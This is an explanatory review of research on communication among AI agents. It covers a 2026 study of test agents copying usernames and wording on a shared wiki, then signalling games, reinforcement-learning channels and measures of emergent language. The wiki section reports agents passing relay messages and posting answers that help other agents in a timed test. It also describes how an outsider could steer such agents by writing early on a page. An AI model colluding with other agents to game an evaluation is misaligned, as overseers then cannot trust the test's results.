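In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on timed research questions left notes for one another on a small public wiki. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 edits under 1,201 usernames, leaving out accounts that never wrote on a page about the questions. A typical username was active for about two hours, while a typical page stayed up for about 15 days. The agents kept no memories between runs, so earlier agents could pass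 information to later ones only through the pages. The wiki had no index, and newcomers could find pages only by guessing their names or checking a feed of recent edits.

For each edit, the researchers reconstructed what the agent could have seen and measured how well that predicted where the agent wrote, what it called itself and how it worded its message. Under exactly proportional copying, an option that makes up 20% of what is visible has a 20% chance of being chosen next, so a graph of that chance against the visible share would have a slope of 1.

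For the choice of page, the slope against visibility, measured as a page's share of the last 100 lines of the feed, was 0.87. Recent visibility mattered more than the number of past writers. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, newcomers chose a page with ten lines in the feed about eight times as often as one with a single line. When pages were about equally visible, past writers beyond the first few made little difference.

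Usernames combined pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contained 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. A newcomer's chance of using a given piece, such as "Scout", was close to that piece's share of recent names. In a fit that included both newer and older names, the last 30 names had a weight of 0.83 and the 30 before them had a weight of 0.19. In another fit, the names of those who had already written on the page had a weight of 0.64 and the feed had a weight of 0.37.

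For wording, the researchers compared 17 pairs of competing forms. The slope was 0.94 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.86 for typographic habits and 0.79 for near-synonyms such as "relay" and "bridge". In 348 cases, most of the earlier uses on the page took one form and most of the recent uses elsewhere took the other, and the agents followed the page 72% of the time. For both names and wording, the page was the best predictor, followed by the feed. Older material was compared only for names, where it was a much weaker predictor.

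De Marzo and colleagues then simulated each choice with a model that contains copying and very little else:

| Choice | What each simulated agent does | Model | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to write | Creates a page with probability 0.26, or picks a random line from the last 100 in the feed | 8.4% of pages attract at least 10 usernames, and 0.5% at least 40 | 9.7% and 0.7% |
| What to call itself | Builds a name from three pieces, inventing each with probability 0.07 or copying it from the last 30 names | 252 different pieces, with 477 uses of the commonest | 256 and 432 |
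| How to word a message | Copies the page, with some chance of using either form regardless | Two uses agree more often on the same page than on different pages, by 0.15 | 0.19 |

The page model is probably the most impressive, because the researchers took its 0.26 from the observed rate of page creation rather than tuning it to fit the results. It also shows how a few pages can attract most of the writers without being better than the rest. Writing on a page puts it back at the top of the feed, where the next newcomer is more likely to see it. For names, the researchers chose 0.07 to match the numbers in the table, so the model's match with the frequencies of the other pieces is a better test. The wording model has two free parameters for each pair of forms, although the paper describes each model as having one.

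### The wording rule

Those two parameters are called floors. If ρ is the share of form A among the uses already on the page, the probability that the next agent writes A is

*P*(A) = *m*_A + (1 − *m*_A − *m*_B) ρ.

The floor *m*_A is the chance that an agent writes A when the page contains only B, and *m*_B is the reverse.

One pair of coined terms was "R4" and "#4", both meaning the fourth round of questions. Agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. A typographic pair was "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed", and agents that saw only the lower-case form still used capitals 14% of the time. Suppose that the opposite floors are 4% and 14%, which would make each pair's total equal to the average for its class (0.09 and 0.28). The rule then gives:

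| Share of the form already on the page | Chance of "R4" | Chance of "CONFIRMED" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 100% | 96% | 86% |

De Marzo and colleagues attribute the floors to the agents' own habits. A language model may write "CONFIRMED" in capitals regardless of what is on the page, but it is less likely to produce a local term on its own.

### Other explanations for the pattern

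In the wiki study, visible material predicted what the agents wrote, but nobody logged what they read. The evidence from the shared store is stronger because Abrahamsson and colleagues recorded what agents read there and could cut off the sharing.

Agents with the same task might make the same choices without copying each other. If a fifth of the active agents were working on one question, its page would fill about a fifth of the feed and attract about a fifth of the new writers, even if they all guessed the page's name. If a quarter of agents always put "Agent" in their usernames, that piece would appear in about a quarter of both recent and new names. Fixed habits wouldn't explain why the last 30 names predicted new names so much better than the 30 before them, but a change of task could. For example, "OECD" was a popular piece on 20 June, and the OECD was one of the questions' sources.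 The wording results are more convincing evidence of copying, since it's hard to see why any question would favour "R4" over "#4".

One agent could also use several usernames, and several agents could share one. An agent that returned to a page under a new name and kept its old habits would look like a newcomer copying the page, so De Marzo and colleagues seem wrong to think that renaming can only make copying look weaker.

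Repeated editing causes a related problem. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, examined pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours. In 88.55% of the pairs, the two edits came from different usernames, but shuffling the usernames at random produced a higher figure. The agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page, so a count of shared pages is not by itself evidence of coordination. De Marzo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting only the first time a username writes on a page or uses a pair of forms.

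Even if the agents did copy, copying explains the form of their messages better than the purpose. The page model takes the number of edits by each agent from the record, so it doesn't explain why they wrote. Murtuza found words associated with passing on messages, such as "relay", "timer" and "urgent", in 31.6% of the revisions. Copying could explain why an agent wrote "relay" rather than "bridge", but probably not why it posted answers that would help agents at an earlier stage of the test.

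### Why early writers can steer later ones

If the wording rule is right, the first writer on a page has a lasting advantage. The page's share of form A tends towards *m*_A/*s*, where *s* is the sum of the two floors. At that point, the next agent's chance of writing A equals the share already there. But the share moves more slowly as uses accumulate. When a page has *n* uses, the next one closes on average only *s*/(*n* + 1) of the remaining distance.

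Suppose the first writer uses "#4" and later agents each add one use. With the floors in the example, "#4" would on average make up 91% of the first ten uses and 82% of the first hundred, although its long-run share is 44%. If the first writer used "confirmed" instead, it would average 78% and 65%, with a long-run share of 50%. Few pages on the wiki would have come close to the long-run share, because the median time between a page's first and last edits was about an hour.

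The feed extends this influence to other pages, because agents on a new page have only the feed to copy. It also gives more influence to anyone who writes at a quiet time, when an edit stays near the top for longer and may be one of the first things the next group sees. Human groups usually include people who remember how things were done before, but every agent on the wiki was new. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that an outsider could steer such a population by writing on the right page early, without access to the models or their instructions.

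Nobody has tested this by planting a term on a wiki and following its spread. False claims may not spread as easily as arbitrary names do, because agents can check some claims. In one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' runs, two agents working on separate problems happened to save their answers under the same name, and the second answer, 77, replaced the first. The first agent read the entry, noted that 77 was incorrect, and submitted its own answer of 52.

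## How agents learn a code from reward

The agents on the wiki could copy each other's wording because they already shared a language. Agents that start without one have to develop a code, which is a shared mapping from situations to messages and from messages to responses. The simplest model is Lewis's two-state signalling game, in which only the sender observes the state and both players get a reward of 1 if the receiver's act matches it. The game has two perfect codes, one that uses signal 1 for state 1 and signal 2 for state 2, and one that swaps the signals.

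Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally and have common knowledge of the game. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains that Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. His version better models programs that start with no information about the game.

### Learning with urns

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analyse a learning rule that needs only a record of past successes. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls that stand for signals. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls that stand for acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind, and a round goes like this:

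1. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends that signal.
2. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and takes that act.
3. Both put their balls back. If the act matched the state, each adds another ball of the same kind.

Here is one way the first five rounds could go. The urn columns give the number of balls for signal 1 and signal 2, and the last column gives the chance of a match in the next round.

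| Round | State, signal, act | Match? | Urn for state 1 | Urn for state 2 | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.514 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | no | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | yes | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.587 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 1 | yes | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.533 |

The first match breaks the symmetry between the two codes. After it, the sender uses signal 1 in state 1 two thirds of the time, and the receiver answers signal 1 with act 1 two thirds of the time. Each habit makes the other more likely to earn a reward. The chance of a match in state 2 falls to 42%, but the average chance across both states rises.

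Round 5 is a setback, because the pair happens to succeed with the signal it had been using for state 2. Hu and colleagues proved that the expected payoff still rises on average despite such setbacks. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* reports a stronger result for two equally likely states, which is that these learners reach a perfect code with probability 1, and only chance determines which one. Learning is slow because each new ball changes the agents' choices less as the urns fill. With 50 balls for each correct pairing and one for each wrong pairing, the pair would still fail in about 4% of rounds.

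### When learners get stuck

With three states, three signals and three acts, learners can settle on a code like this:

- In states 1 and 2 the sender uses signal 1, and the receiver answers with act 1 or act 2 at random.
- In state 3 the sender uses signal 2 or signal 3, and the receiver answers both with act 3.

In this outcome, called partial pooling, signal 1 stands for both states 1 and 2, while two signals stand for state 3. The pair always succeeds in state 3 and succeeds half the time in the other two, for an average of two thirds. They would do better if they used signal 3 only for state 2, but neither can make that change alone. If the sender tries signal 3 in state 2, it gets no reward because the receiver still responds with act 3. If the receiver tries act 2 after signal 3, it fails because the sender still uses that signal for state 3.

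Hu and colleagues proved that urn learners can converge on codes like this and stay there, but their theorem doesn't show how likely this is. *Homonyms and context in signalling game with reinforcement learning* reports that agents in the standard game usually reach a one-to-one code, so the flawed codes are presumably a minority.

Even with only two states, a code is harder to learn if one state is much more common. Suppose state 1 occurs 90% of the time. A receiver that always takes act 1 then gets an average reward of 0.9 while ignoring the signals. Taking act 2 after signal 2 is better only if signal 2 makes state 2 the more likely one, so the sender would have to be more than nine times as likely to send signal 2 in state 2 as in state 1. At the start, however, 45% of rounds end in a match in state 1 and only 5% in a match in state 2, so act 1 comes to dominate both of the receiver's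 urns. The proof for equally likely states does not cover this case, and a pair could probably keep using nearly useless signals for a very long time.

### Neural agents and the referential game

A separate urn for each state is impractical when the states are photographs. A neural network can take the place of the urns by turning an observation *o* into a probability *p*_φ(*m* | *o*) for each message *m*, where φ stands for the network's weights. A standard way to train it is the policy gradient, which Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, use in a form equivalent to

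φ ← φ + α (*r* − *b*) ∇ log *p*_φ(*m* | *o*).

Here *r* is the reward, *b* is a running average of past rewards and α is the learning rate. The last term is the direction in which moving the weights makes *m* more likely after *o*. The update moves the weights in that direction if the reward was above average, much like adding a ball to an urn, and in the opposite direction if it was below average. Because all observations use the same weights, what the network learns from one photograph also affects its messages for similar photographs.

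Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained two networks this way in a referential game, a signalling game about objects. Both agents saw the same two images, drawn from 463 everyday concepts, but only the sender knew which was the target. The sender picked one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, the receiver picked an image, and both received a reward of 1 if the receiver chose the target. After 50,000 training games, every version of the pair succeeded at least 99% of the time.

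Some of the senders used only two symbols. Lazaridou and colleagues interpret these as a rough distinction between living and non-living things, but that would not separate a cat from a dog. The sender could compare the two images, so the symbols may have meant something closer to "the target has more of this feature". The game was fairly easy because another network had already turned the images into useful features, reward came after a single message, and the target was equally likely to be either image, so a receiver that ignored the symbol could do no better than chance.

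### RIAL and DIAL

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of training agents on tasks with several steps. In one of them, Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), sending a message is an action like any other. Each agent uses Q-learning, with separate estimates for its physical actions and its messages, and learns only from the reward. The researchers dropped the usual practice of learning from stored experience, which becomes misleading as the partner changes.

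Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL) is a form of the joint training described earlier, in which the receiver's corrections also reach the sender. To make this possible, the agents send each other real numbers during training. If *L* is the receiver's error, *m* the number that the sender produces and *m̂* the number that arrives, the sender's weights change according to

∂*L*/∂φ = ∂*L*/∂*m̂* · ∂*m̂*/∂*m* · ∂*m*/∂φ.

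The first factor measures how the receiver's error would have changed if the message had been slightly larger. A RIAL sender receives only the reward that followed the message it sent, so it never gets this information.

After training, the agents may send only single bits, so a DIAL sender has to learn numbers that survive rounding. During training the channel therefore adds random noise ε and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

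*m̂* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*m* + ε))).

After training, *m̂* is 1 if *m* is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise usually had a standard deviation of 2. Noise of that size pushes a message of 0.5 to the wrong side of the midpoint about 40% of the time, but a message of 6 only about 0.1% of the time. Training pushes messages towards the extremes, so rounding them loses little.

One task was a riddle about prisoners who are picked at random to enter a room, one at a time, and can leave a light on or off. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three prisoners, both DIAL and RIAL found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. From the third day on, the light showed whether one or two prisoners had already been in the room. With four prisoners, DIAL did best when all agents used a single shared network, while RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than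 agents that couldn't communicate.

In another task, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to convey it to its partner one bit at a time, with no reward until the fifth step. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed. These results were good evidence in 2016 that passing corrections through the channel helps. However, passing corrections this way requires access to every agent's internals during training, which is realistic for a team of robots in a simulator but not for agents with different owners.

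### Making discrete symbols trainable

DIAL's rounding trick suits single bits. A sender with a vocabulary of thousands has to sample one symbol, and sampling blocks the corrections, because a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the sampled symbol the same. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the sampled symbol with a set of weights that change smoothly. For symbols with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*_K, the weight on symbol *k* is

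*w*_k = exp((log *p*_k + *g*_k)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((log *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ).

Each *g*_k is random noise, calculated as −log(−log *u*) from a random number *u* between 0 and 1. This makes the chance that symbol *k* gets the largest weight exactly *p*_k. Lowering the temperature τ concentrates the weight on one symbol. Suppose three symbols have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. The second symbol gets the largest weight. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.27, 0.65 and 0.08, and at τ = 0.1 the second symbol has more than 0.999. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) shows that the weights turn into an ordinary sampled symbol as τ approaches 0. But the corrections also vanish as τ approaches 0, so τ can't be too small.

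A sender can convey more information by sending the weights than by sending a real symbol. Havrylov and Titov found that success fell by up to 20% when agents trained with weights had to switch to real symbols. To avoid this, they used the "straight-through" version, which sends the winning symbol and uses the smooth weights only to work out the corrections. This makes the corrections slightly wrong, but after 400 updates they pointed in a helpful direction more than 99% of the time.

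They tested this on a harder referential game, in which the sender saw only the target and the receiver had to find it among 128 images. Messages could contain up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. The policy gradient usually needed about five times as many updates and produced less successful codes. It did better only when messages were one symbol long, perhaps because its corrections are noisy but right on average, and noise matters less in a simple task.

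### The joint discovery problem

Agents that learn separately, as in RIAL, often fail to communicate at all. A typical failure goes like this:

1. At first the sender's messages are random.
2. A receiver that reacts to them makes its own actions more random and loses reward, so training makes it react less.
3. Once the receiver ignores the messages, the sender gets the same average reward whatever it sends, and its updates cancel out.
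4. Many training methods also give a small bonus for varied behaviour, so that agents keep exploring, and this pushes the messages back towards random.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why chance use of the channel may not break this deadlock. A receiver that has a single best action without any messages should ignore messages that are only slightly informative. The receiver in the game with a 90% state had such an action.

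Foerster and colleagues describe a case without such a default. Each of two agents sees a 0 or a 1, and the reward is +1 or −1, depending on whether the two digits and the receiver's action add up to an even number. Until the receiver uses the messages, every message earns the sender zero on average. DIAL's corrections also depend on what the receiver saw and did each time, so they don't cancel out the way the rewards do.

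### Rewards for speaking and listening

Eccles and colleagues added two terms to the training of agents that otherwise learn separately. Both are losses, quantities that training tries to make small. The sender's loss is

*L*_speak = −λ *H*(*m*) + (*H*(*m* | *x*) − *H*_target)².

*H* is entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The first term pushes the sender to use all its messages about equally often overall, with a strength set by λ. The second pushes it to be fairly predictable in any given situation *x*, with a target entropy of about half the maximum. Together, they make messages depend on what the sender has observed. The target is above zero because training for complete predictability, the more obvious choice, led to poor solutions.

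The receiver's loss is

*L*_listen = −Σₐ | π(*a* | *x*) − π(*a* | *x′*) |,

where *x* is everything the receiver has observed and *x′* is the same record without the messages. If a message raises the chance of going left from 0.5 to 0.9, and right is the only alternative, the loss is −0.8.

The two losses only get the agents to use the channel. Neither specifies what a message should mean, and most ways of making them small are useless for the task. In the two-state game, where *U* = ½ + ½ *x y*, the speaking loss moves the sender's *x* away from zero and the listening loss does the same for the receiver's *y*. The ordinary reward then has a nonzero gradient from which the agents can learn.

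In the first test, each agent saw a handwritten digit, the sender had 20 possible messages, and the receiver had to give the sum. Guessing without communication is right about 10% of the time. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent could find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but couldn't reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search. There were 50 runs of each version. The table gives the share that clearly did better than agents without communication:

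| Added losses | Digit sum | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Speaking | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

This is strong evidence that the difficulty is getting started. In the digit task, the listening loss first increased what the sender could gain from the channel, and the receiver's potential gain followed. The speaking loss had the reverse effect. The speaking loss also did somewhat better than the listening loss in both tasks, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. This fits Blythe and Scott-Phillips's finding that communication evolves more easily when the sender's behaviour comes first.

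The codes were often poor. In the median Treasure Hunt run with both losses, the sender reported only on the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others. The partner did use these reports. When the researchers replaced the messages with a constant symbol for that tunnel, the partner reached it in 36 steps on average instead of 101. Both tasks gave the agents identical rewards, and Eccles and colleagues note that an agent trained to listen would be easier to exploit if the agents' interests differed. Communication is also arguably less emergent when the designers reward it directly, though here they left the meanings of the messages open.

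### Reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others do. Agent *k* gets α*e* + β*c*, where *e* is the ordinary reward, α and β are weights, and

*c* = Σⱼ *D*[ *p*(*aⱼ* | *aₖ*, *sⱼ*) ‖ *p*(*aⱼ* | *sⱼ*) ].

The sum runs over the other agents. The first distribution gives the probability of each action agent *j* could take in situation *sⱼ*, given *k*'s actual action. The second averages *j*'s action probabilities over all the actions *k* might have taken. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which measures how far apart two distributions are.

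For example, suppose that *k* moves half the time, and that *j* goes right with probability 0.9 if *k* moves and 0.3 if *k* stays. Overall, *j* goes right with probability 0.6. Moving then earns *k* an influence reward of 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, and staying earns about 0.18. If *j* ignored *k*, both rewards would be zero.

The experiments used two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and in Harvest they stop growing back if the agents pick too many. The final group scores were:

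| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

In the last version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used its predictions to calculate its own influence, so it didn't need access to their networks.

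One Cleanup agent moved only when it was going for an apple, and a neighbour that couldn't see the apples responded to its movements. The movements seem closer to a true signal than the positions of Grupen and colleagues' pursuers, because the agent received an influence reward for its effect on others. This is only one example, though, and the researchers found it by looking through high-scoring runs.

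When agents had a message channel, the best setting for Cleanup rewarded messages only for influencing other agents. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages has to be helpful, since receivers learn only from ordinary reward and can ignore messages that don't help them. In support of this, they found that agents that were more influenced by messages earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is suggestive, but agents that learned well in general might both earn more and use messages better.

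The scores come from the best settings found for each method, with five runs each. The researchers also dropped Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because that leaves more for the others and inflates the group's score. The agents are rewarded for influence of any kind. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that this reward ignores whether the influence benefits anyone. That paper instead has agents maximise their own control over the future or that of others.

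Eccles and colleagues tried the influence reward in both of their tasks. It never led to communication in 50 runs of the digit task, and it made no significant difference in Treasure Hunt. They reasonably suggest that it failed in the digit task because the most influential message for a given receiver is the same whatever the sender has seen, so the reward does not make messages informative. The reward also gives a sender little to learn from if the receiver ignores its messages. The apple games may have avoided these problems because agents could react to each other in many ways, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

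### Recent work on trained channels

Much recent work on trained channels tries to improve communication over limited ones. *SANEmerg* (2026) filters messages by importance to fit the available bandwidth and penalises complex computation. It reports up to 28% better performance than earlier methods, with 46% less bandwidth and 52% less computation. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, train messages to reduce uncertainty about future states and report better results than earlier methods on narrow channels and on channels that lose messages. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares 29 publications and finds no method that is best for every problem.

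Bandwidth may not be the main obstacle, however. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, compared learned codes with one that they wrote themselves, giving both exactly two bits per decision. One agent could observe which of four values a hidden variable had, and the other had to act on it. The learned channel was a variant of DIAL. The average success rates over 25 runs were:

| Task | Silence | Learned code | Hand-written code |
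|---|---|---|---|
| A drone sees the goal and a ground vehicle drives to it | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Two robot arms move a bar, and one can't see the target | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 |
| Two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The humanoids didn't need messages, because each could feel the other's movements through the object. In the two-arm task, messages were valuable, and the hand-written code shows that two bits were enough, but the learned code was not significantly better than silence. RIAL reached 0.691, significantly better than silence but far below 0.936. So DIAL's 2016 advantage doesn't seem to hold everywhere.

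Chauhan and Bera then restarted training of the learned code with a receiver that had already learned to follow the hand-written code. Success rose to 0.857. This supports the view that the agents could use and keep a good code but couldn't find one from scratch. The size of the improvement is less reliable, because the restarted agents also started with trained movements and had twice as much training in total.

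It is a little surprising that the drone and the vehicle learned so easily, perhaps because they earned nothing without messages. The two arms succeeded about half the time without messages, so they could reasonably ignore the channel. The paper attributes the difference to how strongly the agents' bodies affect each other. It tested the speaking and listening losses on the drone task, where they weren't needed, but tested only RIAL and another DIAL variant on the two arms. It is not yet known whether those losses, or training for more than 15 million steps, would close the gap.

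The codes that did work were specific to each pair. Drones and vehicles from the same run succeeded 98% of the time, but those from different runs succeeded only 14% of the time. In the two-state game, relabelling the signals would make any two perfect codes match, but here the best relabelling the researchers could construct left at least 77% of the gap. This may be partly because the messages carried about as much information about which way the vehicle should steer as about the goal's location.

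## Whether messages are used, and what structure they have

Two agents can appear to communicate while the receiver ignores every message. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on payoff tables like the one for the corridor, with new random payoffs each round. Both agents saw all the payoffs and exchanged one-symbol messages before choosing their actions. The messages came to predict their senders' actions. The researchers then repeated the training, but replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the receiver. The messages the agents sent still predicted their actions just as well, and the agents earned about the same rewards.

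### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if a message changes its behaviour. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement, since a receiver meets it by reacting to a single message. The paper adds a stricter version that accounts for the receiver's sensitivity.

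The usual measure of signalling is the mutual information between messages and situations, or between messages and the sender's actions, with the same formula that Grupen and colleagues used for their pursuers. For listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication, a close relative of Jaques and colleagues' influence reward. The researcher holds the receiver's observation *o* fixed, feeds in each possible message *m*, and records the probability π(*a* | *o*, *m*) of each action:

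*C*(*o*) = Σ_m *p*(*m*) *D*[ π(*a* | *o*, *m*) ‖ π̄(*a* | *o*) ].

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the influence reward; *p*(*m*) is how often the sender would send *m*; and π̄ is the average of π over all messages, weighted by *p*(*m*). The final score is the average of *C* over many situations.

Suppose that food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that only the sender can see it:

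| | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this message if the food is on the left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of this message if the food is on the right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the receiver goes left after this message | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The mutual information between message and food is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. The causal influence is zero, because π equals π̄ after either message. This pair finds the food half the time. If the receiver went left with probability 0.9 after message 1 and 0.1 after message 2, the causal influence would also be 0.53 bits, and the pair would find the food 82% of the time.

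A simpler measure of listening is the mutual information between messages and the receiver's actions across recorded games. It can miss a receiver whose response depends on the situation. If the sender truthfully announces its action and the receiver looks up its best reply in a random payoff table, each announcement will precede each reply equally often, and the measure will be zero. Contrary to Lowe and colleagues, a high value also seems insufficient as evidence of listening, since shared payoffs could produce the same "phantom coordination" that the pursuers showed.

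In the payoff experiment, changing the message had practically no effect on the receiver in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. (The published scores have a floor of 1.386 for the two-action games, the natural logarithm of the number of messages, where the formula above gives zero. The average was 1.408.) The mutual information between senders' messages and actions shows where the false signals came from:

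| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols substituted for messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Each agent normally had one network with two outputs, one for actions and one for messages. As the agent learned to choose good actions, the layers shared by both outputs came to sort situations by the best action. The messages therefore varied with the action, even if nobody trained the agent to send anything useful. The receivers also had little reason to use the messages. When the researchers trained a separate network to predict an agent's action from the payoffs, adding the message made little difference to its accuracy.

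### Silencing, scrambling and replacing messages

These results are a good reason to intervene on messages rather than only record them. The simplest intervention is to silence the channel, usually by feeding the receiver zeros. If the agents then do worse, they may have been using the messages, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted their networks, as it may have with Montes-Gonzalez's beacon pair. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second group without a channel from the start and comparing the two groups' rewards. A difference is good evidence of communication, but equal rewards don't rule it out, because the second group may have found another way to coordinate.

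Scrambling replaces each message with a random one from the usual set, so the receiver still gets familiar inputs, but they no longer match the situation. Scrambling messages after training tests whether the receiver relies on their content. In the payoff experiment, messages were scrambled throughout training, which tests whether they become informative even when no agent can use them.

Researchers can find out what a particular message does by replacing it with another and leaving everything else unchanged, as Eccles and colleagues did with the report on the rightmost tunnel. Causal influence applies this test to every message in turn, but the basic version measures only the effect on the receiver's next action, so it would miss an effect that appears ten steps later.

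Tests of whether agents use messages are less necessary in referential games. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that success in these games trivially depends on a working code, because the receiver cannot otherwise identify the target. Research on them has therefore focused on the structure of the code.

### Compositional codes and topographic similarity

A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way the sender combines them. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) reviews about ten years of attempts to get neural networks to develop such codes. The two most common tests, topographic similarity and success with new combinations of familiar features,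 each appear in 26 of the 35 studies it compares.

Topographic similarity measures whether similar objects have similar messages. It is the correlation, across all pairs of objects, between how much the objects differ and how much their messages differ. Most studies use Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. A score of 1 means the two sets of differences rank the pairs identically, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

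Take four objects and two codes:

- Code A uses *ac* for a red circle, *ad* for a red square, *bc* for a blue circle and *bd* for a blue square.
- Code B uses *ac*, *bd*, *ad* and *bc* for the same objects in the same order.

| Pair | Features that differ | Letters that differ in A | Letters that differ in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
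| Blue square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue square, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Code A scores 1 because its column matches the features exactly. Each column contains only two distinct values, so the rank correlation equals the ordinary correlation. For code B, both columns average 4/3. The products of the deviations from this average add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the score is (−2/3) / (4/3) = −0.5.

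Both codes identify all four objects. Code B has some structure, since its first letter gives the shape. But its second letter gives the colour only in combination with the first, because *c* means red after *a* and blue after *b*.

The measure also penalises harmless variation. Suppose code A had a second word for red, *e*, and used it in the message for the red square, making that message *ed*. Every letter would still have one fixed meaning, but the score would fall from 1 to 0.71.

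### Limits on vocabulary and memory

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) used a question-and-answer game to show that agents have no particular reason to prefer code A. One agent saw an object with one of four colours, one of four styles and one of four shapes. The other had to find out two of these features, such as colour and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions and getting a one-symbol answer to each. The agents trained on 80% of the 64 possible objects, and the researchers tested them on the rest.

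| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Does the answerer have a memory? | Both features right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

All three pairs got every training object right, so these differences did not show up in their reward. With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers as a code for the object, but the pair had no agreed code for new objects.

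In the second setting, the questioner conveyed its whole task with its first symbol, and the answerer used its two answers together to pick out one of the 16 possible combinations. A symbol could mean one thing in the first round and another in the second, which is a more complicated version of code B. The agents had one question symbol for each kind of feature and one answer symbol for each value, so they could have given each symbol a single fixed meaning.

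An answerer without memory can't tell the rounds apart, so it must use its symbols the same way in both. In the third setting, the questions *X*, *Y* and *Z* came to stand for colour, shape and style. The answer 1 meant "blue" after *X* and "triangle" after *Y*. Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers to the right questions.

The experiment is convincing evidence that agents can succeed without a compositional code. It is less clear which restriction produced a compositional code, because the last step removed the memory and cut the vocabulary at the same time. The test was also small, with only 78 questions (six possible tasks for each of about 13 objects, a fifth of the total).

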